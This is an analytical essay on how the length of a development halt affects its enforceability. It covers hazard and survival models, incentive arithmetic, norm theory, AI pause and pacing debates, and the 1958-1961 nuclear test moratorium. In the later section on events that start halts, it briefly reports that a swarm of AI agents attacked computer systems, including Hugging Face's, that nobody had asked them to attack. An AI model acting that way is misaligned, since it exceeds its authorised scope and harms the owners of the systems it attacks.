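# How the length of a development halt changes whether it can be enforced

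## What it means for a halt to hold, and how decay would show

Governments, research funders and companies sometimes halt a kind of work for a time. States have suspended nuclear tests, closed fisheries, withheld money from risky virus experiments and refused to sell advanced technology to rivals. Some of these halts break down within a few years and others last for decades. Many people suspect that halts weaken over time, as the parties forgo more income and outsiders come closer to catching up, until the parties stop complying. If halts weakened in a regular pattern, a planner could estimate in advance how long one would stay enforceable.

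Nuclear testing has had both a short halt and a long one. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That halt lasted under three years. The one that began in the 1990s has lasted about thirty years, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Halts clearly do not all fail at the same age, but this comparison doesn't show whether either halt weakened as it aged, since the first may have been weak from the start.

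### Compliance, effect and enforcement

A *halt* is any agreed or imposed stop to a kind of work. A *moratorium* is a halt that its makers declare temporary, and a *ban* is one that they mean to be permanent. A *conditional pause* starts or ends on a stated condition instead of a date. These labels don't reliably indicate how long a halt will last. Eisenhower's one-year moratorium ran for nearly three years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant as a permanent ban but has never entered into force, so states have since kept up only an informal moratorium.

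People who say that a halt is holding usually mean *compliance*, which is when conduct matches the rule. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates this from *effectiveness*, the degree to which a rule changes conduct in the desired direction. For most of their history, the whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits still seem to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months.

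A halt is *enforceable* if someone can detect breaches and penalize them heavily enough that those bound by the halt mostly comply. Good compliance doesn't prove that a halt is enforceable, because a halt with no inspectors and no penalties will still have a spotless record if nobody wants to do the forbidden work. That record doesn't show what will happen once somebody does want to do it.

Raustiala's example of the former Soviet states shows how compliance alone can mislead us about whether a treaty has decayed. Their economies shrank so much in the 1990s that they complied perfectly with many environmental treaties by accident, and Raustiala expected breaches when output recovered. An observer who tracked only compliance would conclude from those breaches that the treaties had decayed, even though the treaties had never constrained these states and only the economy had changed.

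A halt should therefore be judged by how much it changes what the parties would have done without it. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call this difference the "depth of cooperation" in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They model two states that each impose a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut deepens, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a heavier punishment. A 5% cut needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of much more than 37%.

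Those figures depend on one set of assumptions about tariffs, but the reasoning also applies to halts, except that a halt's depth can change while its wording stays the same. A state gives up little under a test ban when it has no new warhead to test, and a good deal more when it has one, so a halt can become too deep for its penalties to enforce. It can also become shallower if the parties lose interest in the work.

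### Erosion and collapse

*Collapse* is the open end of a halt, when a party resumes the work or withdraws. *Erosion* is a gradual loss of effect, through exemptions, narrow definitions, cheating or outsiders, while the halt formally stands. A study that looks only for collapse can miss most of the decay. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations active since 1950 by how well they still functioned. About 52% were alive, about 10% were dead, and about 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held meetings but made little progress on their mandates. The Arab Maghreb Union went dormant four months after its founding in 1988, but a dataset that scholars commonly use still records it as existing continuously.

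Gray's tests, which ask whether a body meets and whether it makes progress, suit organisations with staff and a budget. Gray notes that agreements without a secretariat need other criteria, partly because they cost nothing to keep formally in force. Many halts are of that sort, so there is even less reason to formally end one that no longer works. The natural measure of erosion is the amount of forbidden work that still goes on, whether under exemption, in secret or among outsiders, compared with an estimate of how much would go on without a halt. That estimate is always contestable, whereas recording a collapse requires only a date.

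Even dating the end of a halt takes some care, because one party's exit does not necessarily end the whole arrangement. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that only one in six withdrawals from international organisations is followed by the organisation's death. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States did the same within weeks, and the halt was over. North Korea's six tests did not lead other states to resume testing. A count that treats every exit as a collapse would miss this difference.

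### Hazard and survival

The standard tool for asking whether things fail more readily as they age is the *hazard*: the chance that a halt still standing at the start of a period ends during it. Demographers use the same measure for deaths and divorces, and engineers for breakdowns. To find the share of halts that survive a given number of years, one multiplies together the chances of getting through each year. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the share standing after n years is

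(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If halts face a constant hazard of 10% a year, 59% are still in force after five years and 35% after ten. Most end within the decade, but they don't decay, because a halt that reaches its ninth year is as likely to end that year as it was in its first. If the hazard instead starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points a year, 73% are still in force after five years and 31% after ten. These halts do weaken with age, and their hazard reaches 20% by the tenth year.

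After ten years, the constant hazard would leave about seven of twenty halts in place and the rising hazard about six, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. Evidence of decay therefore has to come from when the halts ended, and for most kinds of halt there are few past endings to study. The analysis also has to include halts that are still running, because they could have ended in any of the years so far and did not. A sample of only finished halts would make all halts look short-lived.

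### Why pooled records mislead

Suppose half of all halts have a hazard of 30% a year and the other half 3%, and these rates never change. The pooled hazard falls from 16.5% in the first year to about 7% in the sixth, even though no halt has grown stronger. It falls because the fragile halts tend to fail sooner. After five years only 17% of them remain, compared with 86% of the sturdy ones, so most of the surviving halts are sturdy.

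| | Hazard in year 1 | Hazard in year 6 | Hazard in year 10 | Standing after 5 years | Standing after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 59% | 35% |
| Rising hazard | 2% | 12% | 20% | 73% | 31% |
| Half fragile, half sturdy | 16.5% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 51% | 38% |

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects a series of such illusions. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. Individuals may be steadily reforming, but the rate would also fall if the group contained "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant risk, because the incorrigible would soon reoffend and drop out of the count. Divorce rates rise and then fall over the years of marriage, and a mixture of couples can produce that pattern even when no couple goes through a "seven-year itch". Pooling the two nuclear test halts creates a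 similar illusion. The hazard is zero for two years, 50% in the third and zero ever since, but that is not a good reason to think the third year is especially dangerous.

The loss of fragile cases can only push the pooled hazard down. In some of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the pooled hazard falls for a time even though the risk is rising in every group. A falling pooled hazard is therefore weak evidence that halts strengthen with age. A rising one is better evidence that something is getting worse, because the increase in risk must be large enough to outweigh the loss of fragile cases.

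It does not show what is getting worse, however. Vaupel and Yashin also consider a machine with a spare part, which fails only when both parts have failed. Suppose a halt has two supports, say a domestic law and a rival's restraint, and either is enough to sustain it. If the first has a 10% chance of failing each year and the second 5%, the hazard for the halt is 0.5% in the first year and about 4.5% in the tenth. The hazard rises even though neither support has weakened with age and no pressure has built up, because a halt that has lasted longer is more likely to have only one support left.

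Selection also operates before a halt begins, because states choose which treaties to sign and seldom work hard on ones they expect to break. Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors replied with a story about a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras had probably switched to easier music. A good compliance record may likewise reflect modest demands. Downs and his co-authors admit that their measure of how much a treaty demands is crude, and their argument does not prove that demanding agreements fail without punishment, but it does mean that compliance figures are not enough to decide whether enforcement matters.

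The parties also choose the planned length, often based on the trouble they expect. A government that expects strong pressure to resume will be tempted to promise only a year, while one with little to gain from the work can more easily promise a permanent halt. Long halts would then outlast short ones even if the planned length had no effect. When Eisenhower made his one-year offer, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing.

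Some breaches may also go undetected. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and very small explosions might escape detection, partly because inspectors have no right to short-notice visits until the treaty enters into force. President Trump has accused both Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which the explosion is muffled by an underground cavity. The aim is to get better at detecting such tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

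If the allegation about 2020 is true, more than five years passed between the breach and the public accusation. The whaling record has a similar gap, because the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear compliant. Such gaps can make a halt seem to hold for years and then suddenly fail, when the cheating was happening all along. Better detection can also mislead, by making a steady rate of cheating look like an increase.

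### What predictable decay would have to mean

"Halts decay" is too vague to test unless it specifies collapse or erosion. Decay by collapse means that, among halts that were alike at the outset, the hazard (the chance that a surviving halt ends in a given year) rises with age. Showing that most halts eventually end is not enough, because a constant hazard would produce the same result. Decay by erosion means that the forbidden work increases year after year towards the level it would have reached with no halt. The two need not occur together. A halt with many exemptions may never collapse, because nobody has much reason left to leave it.

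Calling the decay "predictable" is a stronger claim, because it means that someone who knew only what the parties knew at the start should be able to forecast the timing better than by assuming the same risk every year. If halts mostly end in political crises that can happen at any point, as the Berlin crisis did in 1961, knowing a halt's age doesn't help. The decay might still be predictable from some other measure, such as the profit forgone or how far outsiders trail, but the forecast would have to name that measure beforehand, since one chosen after the collapse could be made to fit any halt.

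Stated this way, the claim can be tested. It is wrong about collapse if, among comparable halts, older ones are no more likely than newer ones to end in the coming year, and wrong about erosion if exemptions and cheating level off after an early rise.

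## Three views of what time does to a halt

People who expect halts to weaken with age usually argue that the longer a halt runs, the more valuable the forbidden work becomes and the closer outsiders get to being able to do it. Many scholars of treaties and norms expect halts to strengthen with age, because the affected industries turn to other work and abstaining becomes a habit. A third possibility is that age matters little, and halts end because of a crisis, a new government or a broken promise.

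### Halts wear out

Suppose a party to a halt weighs what it would gain by breaking the halt against what it would lose. Call the gain at time t G(t). If the party breaks the halt, others detect the breach with probability p and impose a penalty F. The party also gives up V, the value to it of the halt continuing, which includes its rivals' restraint. It complies as long as

G(t) < p × F + V.

This is a simpler variant of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to the political scientist Dai. In any single round, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they keep cooperating than if both cheat. Because more rounds may follow, each can punish the other for cheating. Institutions help by showing who has complied.

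Take a gain that starts at 10 and grows 20% a year, a detection probability of 0.5, a penalty of 40 and a continuing value of 10. The expected cost of a breach is 0.5 × 40 + 10 = 30. The party stops complying once its gain has tripled, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.2, or about 6.0 years. Raising detection to 0.8 lifts the cost to 42 and postpones the break to about 7.9 years. For a starting gain G₀ that grows at a rate g, compliance lasts

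t* = ln((p × F + V) / G₀) / ln(1 + g).

| Change to the example | Compliance lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 years |
| Detection is 0.8 | 7.9 years |
| Detection is certain | 8.8 years |
| Gain grows 10% a year | 11.5 years |
| Gain grows 50% a year | 2.7 years |
| Detection starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth each year | 4.5 years |
| Penalty also grows 20% a year | Indefinitely |

With these invented numbers, even certain detection extends the halt by less than three years, while halving the growth of the gain extends it by more than five. If the penalty grows as fast as the gain, the halt never fails.

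A halt that decayed on a known schedule would fail ahead of that schedule, because the continuing value is worth 10 only while the parties expect the halt to go on. If everyone can work out that it will fail after six years, there is nothing left to preserve as that date approaches, so the party does better to break the halt a little sooner. Its rivals can work that out too, so they expect an even earlier end. The expected end keeps moving earlier until it reaches 3.8 years, because before then the expected penalty alone outweighs the gain from breaking the halt.

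Those who never joined a halt also limit how long it can last. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes this point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He calls for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing progress in AI capabilities without stopping it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

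According to the essay, democracies can also slow down only by as much as American companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", a limit quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise describes the democracies' task as largely not squandering their advantage.

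How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. If the leader is L months ahead and then moves at a fraction s of its rivals' pace, they catch up after L / (1 − s) months. A nine-month lead lasts nine months if the leader stops completely, eighteen months at half its rivals' pace, and three years at three-quarters. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause" based on the same reasoning, in which the West should pause for just under two years if it is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The overview acknowledges that nobody may know how long the lead is or when dangerous AI is close.

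David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, draws a harsher conclusion from the same premise. In June he said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could hand the lead to China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed pacing, Sacks told them to go ahead without the government. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...". He opposed the antitrust waiver that would let the companies coordinate, which he called forming a cartel, and any approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

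Companies would have little reason to keep to a slowdown on Sacks's terms. Product liability punishes a company for the harm its product does, but not for breaking a promise to go slowly. With no penalty for a breach, only the continuing value of 10 would restrain the parties. In the worked example, the gain from a breach on the first day is also 10, so the pledge would fail at once.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics argued later that year that a pause would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. According to *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose gave as a reason that training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller. Laboratories would also exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and the least cautious researchers would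 take jobs in countries that had not paused. As those countries caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, and governments would find it hard to lift it gradually.

An abrupt end to a halt matters because of the *overhang*, the progress that builds up during the halt and that developers can release quickly afterwards. Chips keep improving during the halt, so the reward for resuming work on the largest models grows each year. Detection may be poor from the start. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that breaches would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few.

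The argument's weakest part is its assumptions about rivals. In reply to the argument about America's lead, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its lead in computing power, about nine to one, which is worth years, while its research lead is worth months. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then match the rival's pace with a fraction of its hardware and use the rest for safety and security.

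Rivals may also slow down when the leader does. The essay *America First* suggests that pacing in the United States would probably slow the open models that other countries release, though it calls this speculation. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one. A treaty that China signed and kept would remove the deadline.

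Those who expect a halt to weaken over time can answer that each of these advantages can fade too. A lead in chips lasts only as long as rivals cannot buy or make enough of them, and Parrack grants that a state could wipe out much of the research lead overnight by stealing trained models or copying secret techniques. A mutual pause removes the outside rivals, but its members are still tempted to cheat, and more strongly because the others have stopped. A short halt can still be worthwhile. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* holds that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

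### Halts settle in

The gain from a breach need not grow over time in the incentive model. A company barred from a kind of work sells the equipment, its specialists retrain or retire, and anyone who wants to resume must first pay to rebuild. Meanwhile, inspectors get better at detecting breaches. Suppose the gain in the example shrinks by 10% a year for five years, while the probability of detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The gain then falls from 10 to 5.9 and the expected cost of a breach rises from 30 to 42, so the margin widens from 20 to 36.

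Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that a state keeps recalculating whether its treaties still serve its interests, because analysis takes up officials' scarce time. Unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed, following the rule is the efficient course. Students of organisations reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Bureaucracies run on routines, and a treaty becomes one of them, so an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do.

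The way governments make treaties adds to the inertia. For the 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the final American position, and nine other bodies cleared it, including the Commerce Department and NASA. Chayes and Chayes think officials partly discover their country's interests through such bargaining, so the resulting treaty already reflects those interests to some degree. Undoing it would mean negotiating again with everyone who had agreed.

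On this account, a halt is unlikely to collapse but could easily erode. Chayes and Chayes observe that officials who dislike a treaty usually fight it during implementation, by arguing over what its words mean and what it requires. A government could obey a halt for decades while its lawyers steadily narrowed what the halt covered.

Over time, people can come to believe in what they first did out of habit. Political scientists define a *norm* as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) argues that norms have a life cycle. Campaigners first promote a norm against resistance. Once a critical mass of states has accepted it, the norm reaches a tipping point and many other states follow in a "cascade". In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that obeying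 it provokes no reaction. Women's suffrage, for example, began as a demand in a handful of countries and became an international norm.

If a halt follows this path, it is most fragile when young. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, domestic politics influences a norm most strongly early on, and much less once the norm is part of international institutions. They also suggest looking for justifications as a way to observe a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. By that test, a halt is becoming established if those who break it try to justify doing so, and weakening if they stop offering justifications.

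Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo" applies this kind of reasoning to explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Tannenwald argues that deterrence cannot be the only reason, because American leaders also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Over time, using the bomb came to seem illegitimate as well as dangerous.

Some halts are poor candidates for a taboo. Norms carry a moral judgement about what decent people or civilised states do, and it is easier to attach that judgement to destroying a city than to catching cod. A moratorium is also harder to turn into a taboo because it is explicitly temporary, which implies that the work may be acceptable later. A norm against resuming alone could still form, but it would be weaker than a belief that the work is wrong.

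Halts can also gain domestic supporters. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) explains that international institutions may have little power to enforce anything, but they can mobilise domestic groups that favour compliance, and few governments are entirely insensitive to domestic pressure. Firms that have invested in substitutes, or scientists whose grants depend on monitoring, have reason to support a halt. The groups that lose from it can organise too, so much depends on which side is still in business ten years later. For example, a fishing fleet will go on lobbying against a halt if subsidies save it from being scrapped.

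Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection about treaties also applies to halts, because a shallow halt will look settled from the day it begins. Duck of Minerva notes that some scholars go further and think institutions merely screen out those least likely to comply. We would expect thirty quiet years if the norm had been internalised, but also if breaking the halt had never offered enough gain to tempt anyone.

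The reply is that a halt can become shallow because it worked. If abstention has dismantled an industry, the halt is easy to keep now, even though it was hard to keep at first. Showing that this happened requires evidence of how badly the parties wanted to do the work at the start, and whether they lost interest because of the halt or for unrelated reasons. Counting breaches won't help. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and ask how a count should treat Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They defend a general propensity to comply as a useful working assumption, which is a more modest claim than that halts grow stronger with age.

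Some people worry that halts tend to become entrenched. *Pause For Thought* recounts that Matthew Barnett, in the 2023 debate on AI, warned that the length of a pause might be hard to control once it had started. He cited supposedly temporary moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and various kinds of genetic engineering that became permanent. He also cited regulators so strict that the work they oversaw more or less ceased, as nuclear power plant construction in the United States did for several decades. Germany is another example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its government took the oldest reactors offline for what it said would be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last nuclear plants in 2023.

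The nuclear test example is weaker than it looks, because the moratorium had already collapsed when a new agreement banned above-ground tests in 1963. But the German case shows how a short halt can outlast its stated term when public opinion turns against the work. This is especially likely if resuming requires proof of safety and nobody can say what would count as proof. Officials then have a reason to keep extending the halt, since they will be blamed if they approve a resumption that goes wrong but seldom for adding another year.

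Barnett did not expect an indefinite pause to be stable. He thought it would either collapse, releasing the overhang all at once, or need increasingly draconian international pressure to survive. He expected the pause to become politically entrenched even as technology undermined it, and he was more open to a system of licences. David Manheim, who favoured a pause until regulators were in place, came to accept that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. He doubted that governments would indefinitely keep a policy that everyone agreed had become irrelevant.

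*Pause For Thought* mostly favors a temporary pause, because even voters who dislike AI would object once the rules reached their laptops and gaming machines. It gives California as a possible counterexample. California has nearly banned new housing without becoming anything like a police state, which it suggests people a century ago would have thought impossible.

### Events and terms end halts

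On this view, most halts end as the first nuclear test halt did, in a crisis that could have come at almost any time. If the gain in the worked example stays at 10 and the loss from a breach stays at 30, the party will break the halt only if something adds more than 20 to the gain, such as a war scare or a discovery that makes the forbidden work far more valuable. If such shocks happen about once in ten years, the hazard is roughly 10% in both the first year and the thirtieth.

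Machiavelli also emphasized changed circumstances. In a passage that Chayes and Chayes quote, he advised a prudent ruler to break a promise when keeping it would do harm and "when the reasons that made him promise are no longer relevant". Chayes and Chayes disagree with him about how readily states break their word, but they too say that officials follow a rule until they see convincing evidence that the situation has changed since they agreed to it. In both accounts, the passage of time alone does not reopen the question of whether to comply.

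A change of government is the most regular event of this kind. New ministers did not make the promise, and they may owe their election to people the halt has hurt. They also tend to review their predecessors' policies, which forces officials to reconsider whether the halt is worth keeping, a question they had routinely skipped. The risk then depends on when elections fall, so a two-year-old halt that faces an election next month could be in more danger than a twenty-year-old one whose supporters have just won.

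Unmet promises can do similar damage. Parties often accept a halt in return for something, such as a scientific review, compensation, or matching restraint by a rival. If the review never produces a report or the rival breaks its word, they may suddenly see no value in continuing the halt. In the example, what a party expects to lose by breaching then falls from 30 to 20, and a shock half as large as before is enough to end the halt. But a halt can survive broken expectations, as the informal moratorium on nuclear tests has outlived hopes that the 1996 treaty would soon enter into force.

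The terms of a halt can make it more likely to end at particular times. Suppose a halt comes up for renewal every three years, with a 20% chance of ending in each renewal year and a 2% chance in every other year. About 45% of such halts would survive nine years. The average chance of ending is a little over 8% a year, but nearly all of the risk falls in the third, sixth and ninth years. An analyst who pooled many three-year moratoria would find a rise in failures in the third year, but this pattern would come from the drafting and would disappear if the next halt ran for five years. Brookings expected this sort of trouble from the six-month AI pause. As expiry approached, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it, and others to change its rules, so companies could not plan their hiring or research.

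Events can start halts as well as end them, and the recent calls to slow AI show how suddenly support can arrive. Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. On the day his essay appeared, 51 days before the midterm elections, leaders connected with the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. A commitment that begins this way may depend more on whether people remember the incident and who wins the next election than on how many months it has lasted.

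Several proposals for AI already tie the end of a halt to an event. Manheim's halt would last only until a regulator was operating. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Such a pause might end after three months or after five years, so the state of the talks would be a better guide to when it will end than the time elapsed.

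Lifland accepts that the American lead is short, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also starts from the rivalry with China, but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The two disagree about how long it would take to make AI safe and whether China would agree to a deal, and knowing the length of the lead would not resolve either disagreement.

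People who think halts wear out have a good reply, which is that an event ends a halt only because time has already weakened it. If the gain from breaking the halt grows 20% a year, ending it takes a shock of more than 20 at the start, 12.7 after three years and 5.1 after five. A historian would find a crisis or an election just before the end of every halt and might blame it, although the same event would not have ended the halt earlier.

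To answer this, someone who thinks halts end mainly because of events has to say in advance which events are dangerous, and show that halts end more often in the months after them than at other times. If pressure builds over time, it should take a smaller shock to end an old halt than a young one, and an old halt that survives a severe crisis is evidence that pressure has not built. Both sides could also be right about the same halt. If governments reconsider only after a shock, they may stand to gain more than they would lose by breaking the halt years before anyone notices, and the next shock, even a minor one, will then end it.

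### Where the views part

All three views use the same inequality but differ on how its terms change over time. As an example, suppose the expected cost of a breach stays at 30 and the gain starts at 10. Each year, a shock adds between 0 and 25 to the gain for that year only, with every amount equally likely. The halt ends in the first year when the gain and the shock together exceed 30.

| | Halts wear out | Halts settle in | Events end halts |
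|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in the gain | +20% | −10% | None |
| Hazard in year 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Hazard in year 3 | 38% | 12% | 20% |
| Hazard in year 6 | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| Standing after six years | 1% | 48% | 26% |

The hazards under the three views start out equal and are far apart by the sixth year, so the dates when past halts ended could in principle show which view is right. But the dates are hard to interpret because samples are small and fragile halts end early. Direct measures of the pressure on a halt are therefore useful too. If halts wear out, forgone profits, lobbying and the price of whatever the halt makes scarce should all rise. If halts settle in, these should fall, perhaps after some bad early years. If events mostly determine whether a halt lasts, these should jump at times but show no trend.

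The pattern of exemptions is a separate way to test the three views. If a halt wears down over time, exemptions should spread year after year, because an exemption relieves the pressure more easily than open defiance does. If the norm theories are right, people should argue over definitions early on and then less once officials have a settled practice, though the bureaucratic infighting that Chayes and Chayes describe could last much longer. If terms and events matter most, exemptions should come in batches, at reviews and after changes of government.

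The views also differ on how outsiders would behave. The lead argument holds only if outsiders close the gap at a fairly steady rate, whatever the halted parties do. Outsiders might instead depend on the leaders' discoveries and slow down with them, join the halt as the norm spreads, or leap ahead after a theft or breakthrough whose timing nobody could have predicted.

In the incentive model, a known end date weakens a halt because continuing it has no value just before that date. Barnett worries, however, that without a binding end date a halt may continue long after the reason for it has gone. If halts mostly end at moments written into their own texts, the choice of date is one of the few causes of collapse that drafters control.

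## Does the risk of collapse rise with time? The nuclear test halts

Nuclear testing is a good first case because large explosions are hard to hide and governments have stopped testing several times under different conditions. The Soviet Union halted alone in 1958, with the United States and Britain from 1958 to 1961, and alone again in 1985. France suspended its tests in 1992. All four halts collapsed within four years. A fifth, among the main nuclear powers, began in the 1990s and still holds.

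### The halt of 1958 to 1961

The three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and fear of radioactive fallout turned much of the world against testing. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. According to Burr and Montford, this put Washington under political pressure, and Eisenhower first agreed to a conference of scientists on ways to monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower made his offer of a one-year halt. All three countries then hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, which ended the Soviet Union's unilateral halt after about six months.

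That rush probably made the joint halt easy to keep at first, because laboratories with fresh results to analyse have less need for another test until they have drawn up new designs. Some of the later pressure to resume testing may therefore have been a return to the normal level of demand for tests.

Nobody built the 170 posts, so each side had to rely on its own instruments. Negotiators spent the halt arguing about who would staff the posts and whether the host country could veto inspections. New American data, which later proved wrong, suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing, and critics of the halt worked out elaborate theories of how the other side could cheat.

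The American pledge expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and the halt continued for another twenty months without a firm American promise. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and tested three more times before the halt collapsed. The Soviet Union complained that a NATO member was testing while its allies abstained, but none of the three powers resumed.

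That spring the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which would have been under a moratorium. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris. Then on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement disappeared, but the testing halt continued through that crisis too.

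Meanwhile the United States made a small exception for itself. Its weapons designers had reason to think that one design in the stockpile was not "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in its conventional explosive might set off a nuclear explosion. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Eisenhower approved a series of very small underground tests near Los Alamos, some of which released nuclear energy, and the designers found and corrected the fault. Even tests this small eroded the halt, and any nuclear power could give the same reason for conducting them.

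### Why the Soviet Union resumed

Six days after the first Soviet test of September 1961, American intelligence analysts explained in a secret estimate why they thought the Soviets had resumed testing. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian, is about as close as the record comes to direct support for the view that halts become more likely to collapse the longer they last. The analysts wrote that the Soviets had acquired more technical reasons to test "as time passed". They wanted to develop missile defences, probably the most urgent need, as well as very large bombs, lighter small ones and designs that used less nuclear material. Khrushchev said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. The analysts called these requirements "a major factor of increasing weight".

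They also thought that the crisis over West Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. Moscow had spent the summer trying to frighten the West into concessions with an air show, a suspension of troop cuts and a larger defence budget. None of this had worked, and a nuclear test was a stronger signal. The analysts dated the decision to late July, when Moscow had political as well as military reasons to test.

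The estimate also suggests that fear of blame had held both sides back from testing. In the spring of 1961, Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume first, which would have let them test without being blamed. By July or August, the United States appeared not to have decided to resume, so the Soviets had to choose whether to go first. They made the announcement two days before a conference of non-aligned states in Belgrade, probably because they expected the conference to condemn whoever resumed. This timing suggests that the Soviet government still cared about the halt.

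The estimate is limited evidence because the analysts were inferring motives from outside and admitted that they knew too little about the new tests to say what they were for. But their account matches the mixed case, in which pressure to resume testing builds over time and a crisis then ends the halt. The halt survived the U-2 affair at eighteen months and failed over Berlin at thirty-four, as it would if the gain from testing had grown in between. Berlin could also simply have been the worse crisis, and nobody can measure the two crises well enough to tell which explanation is right.

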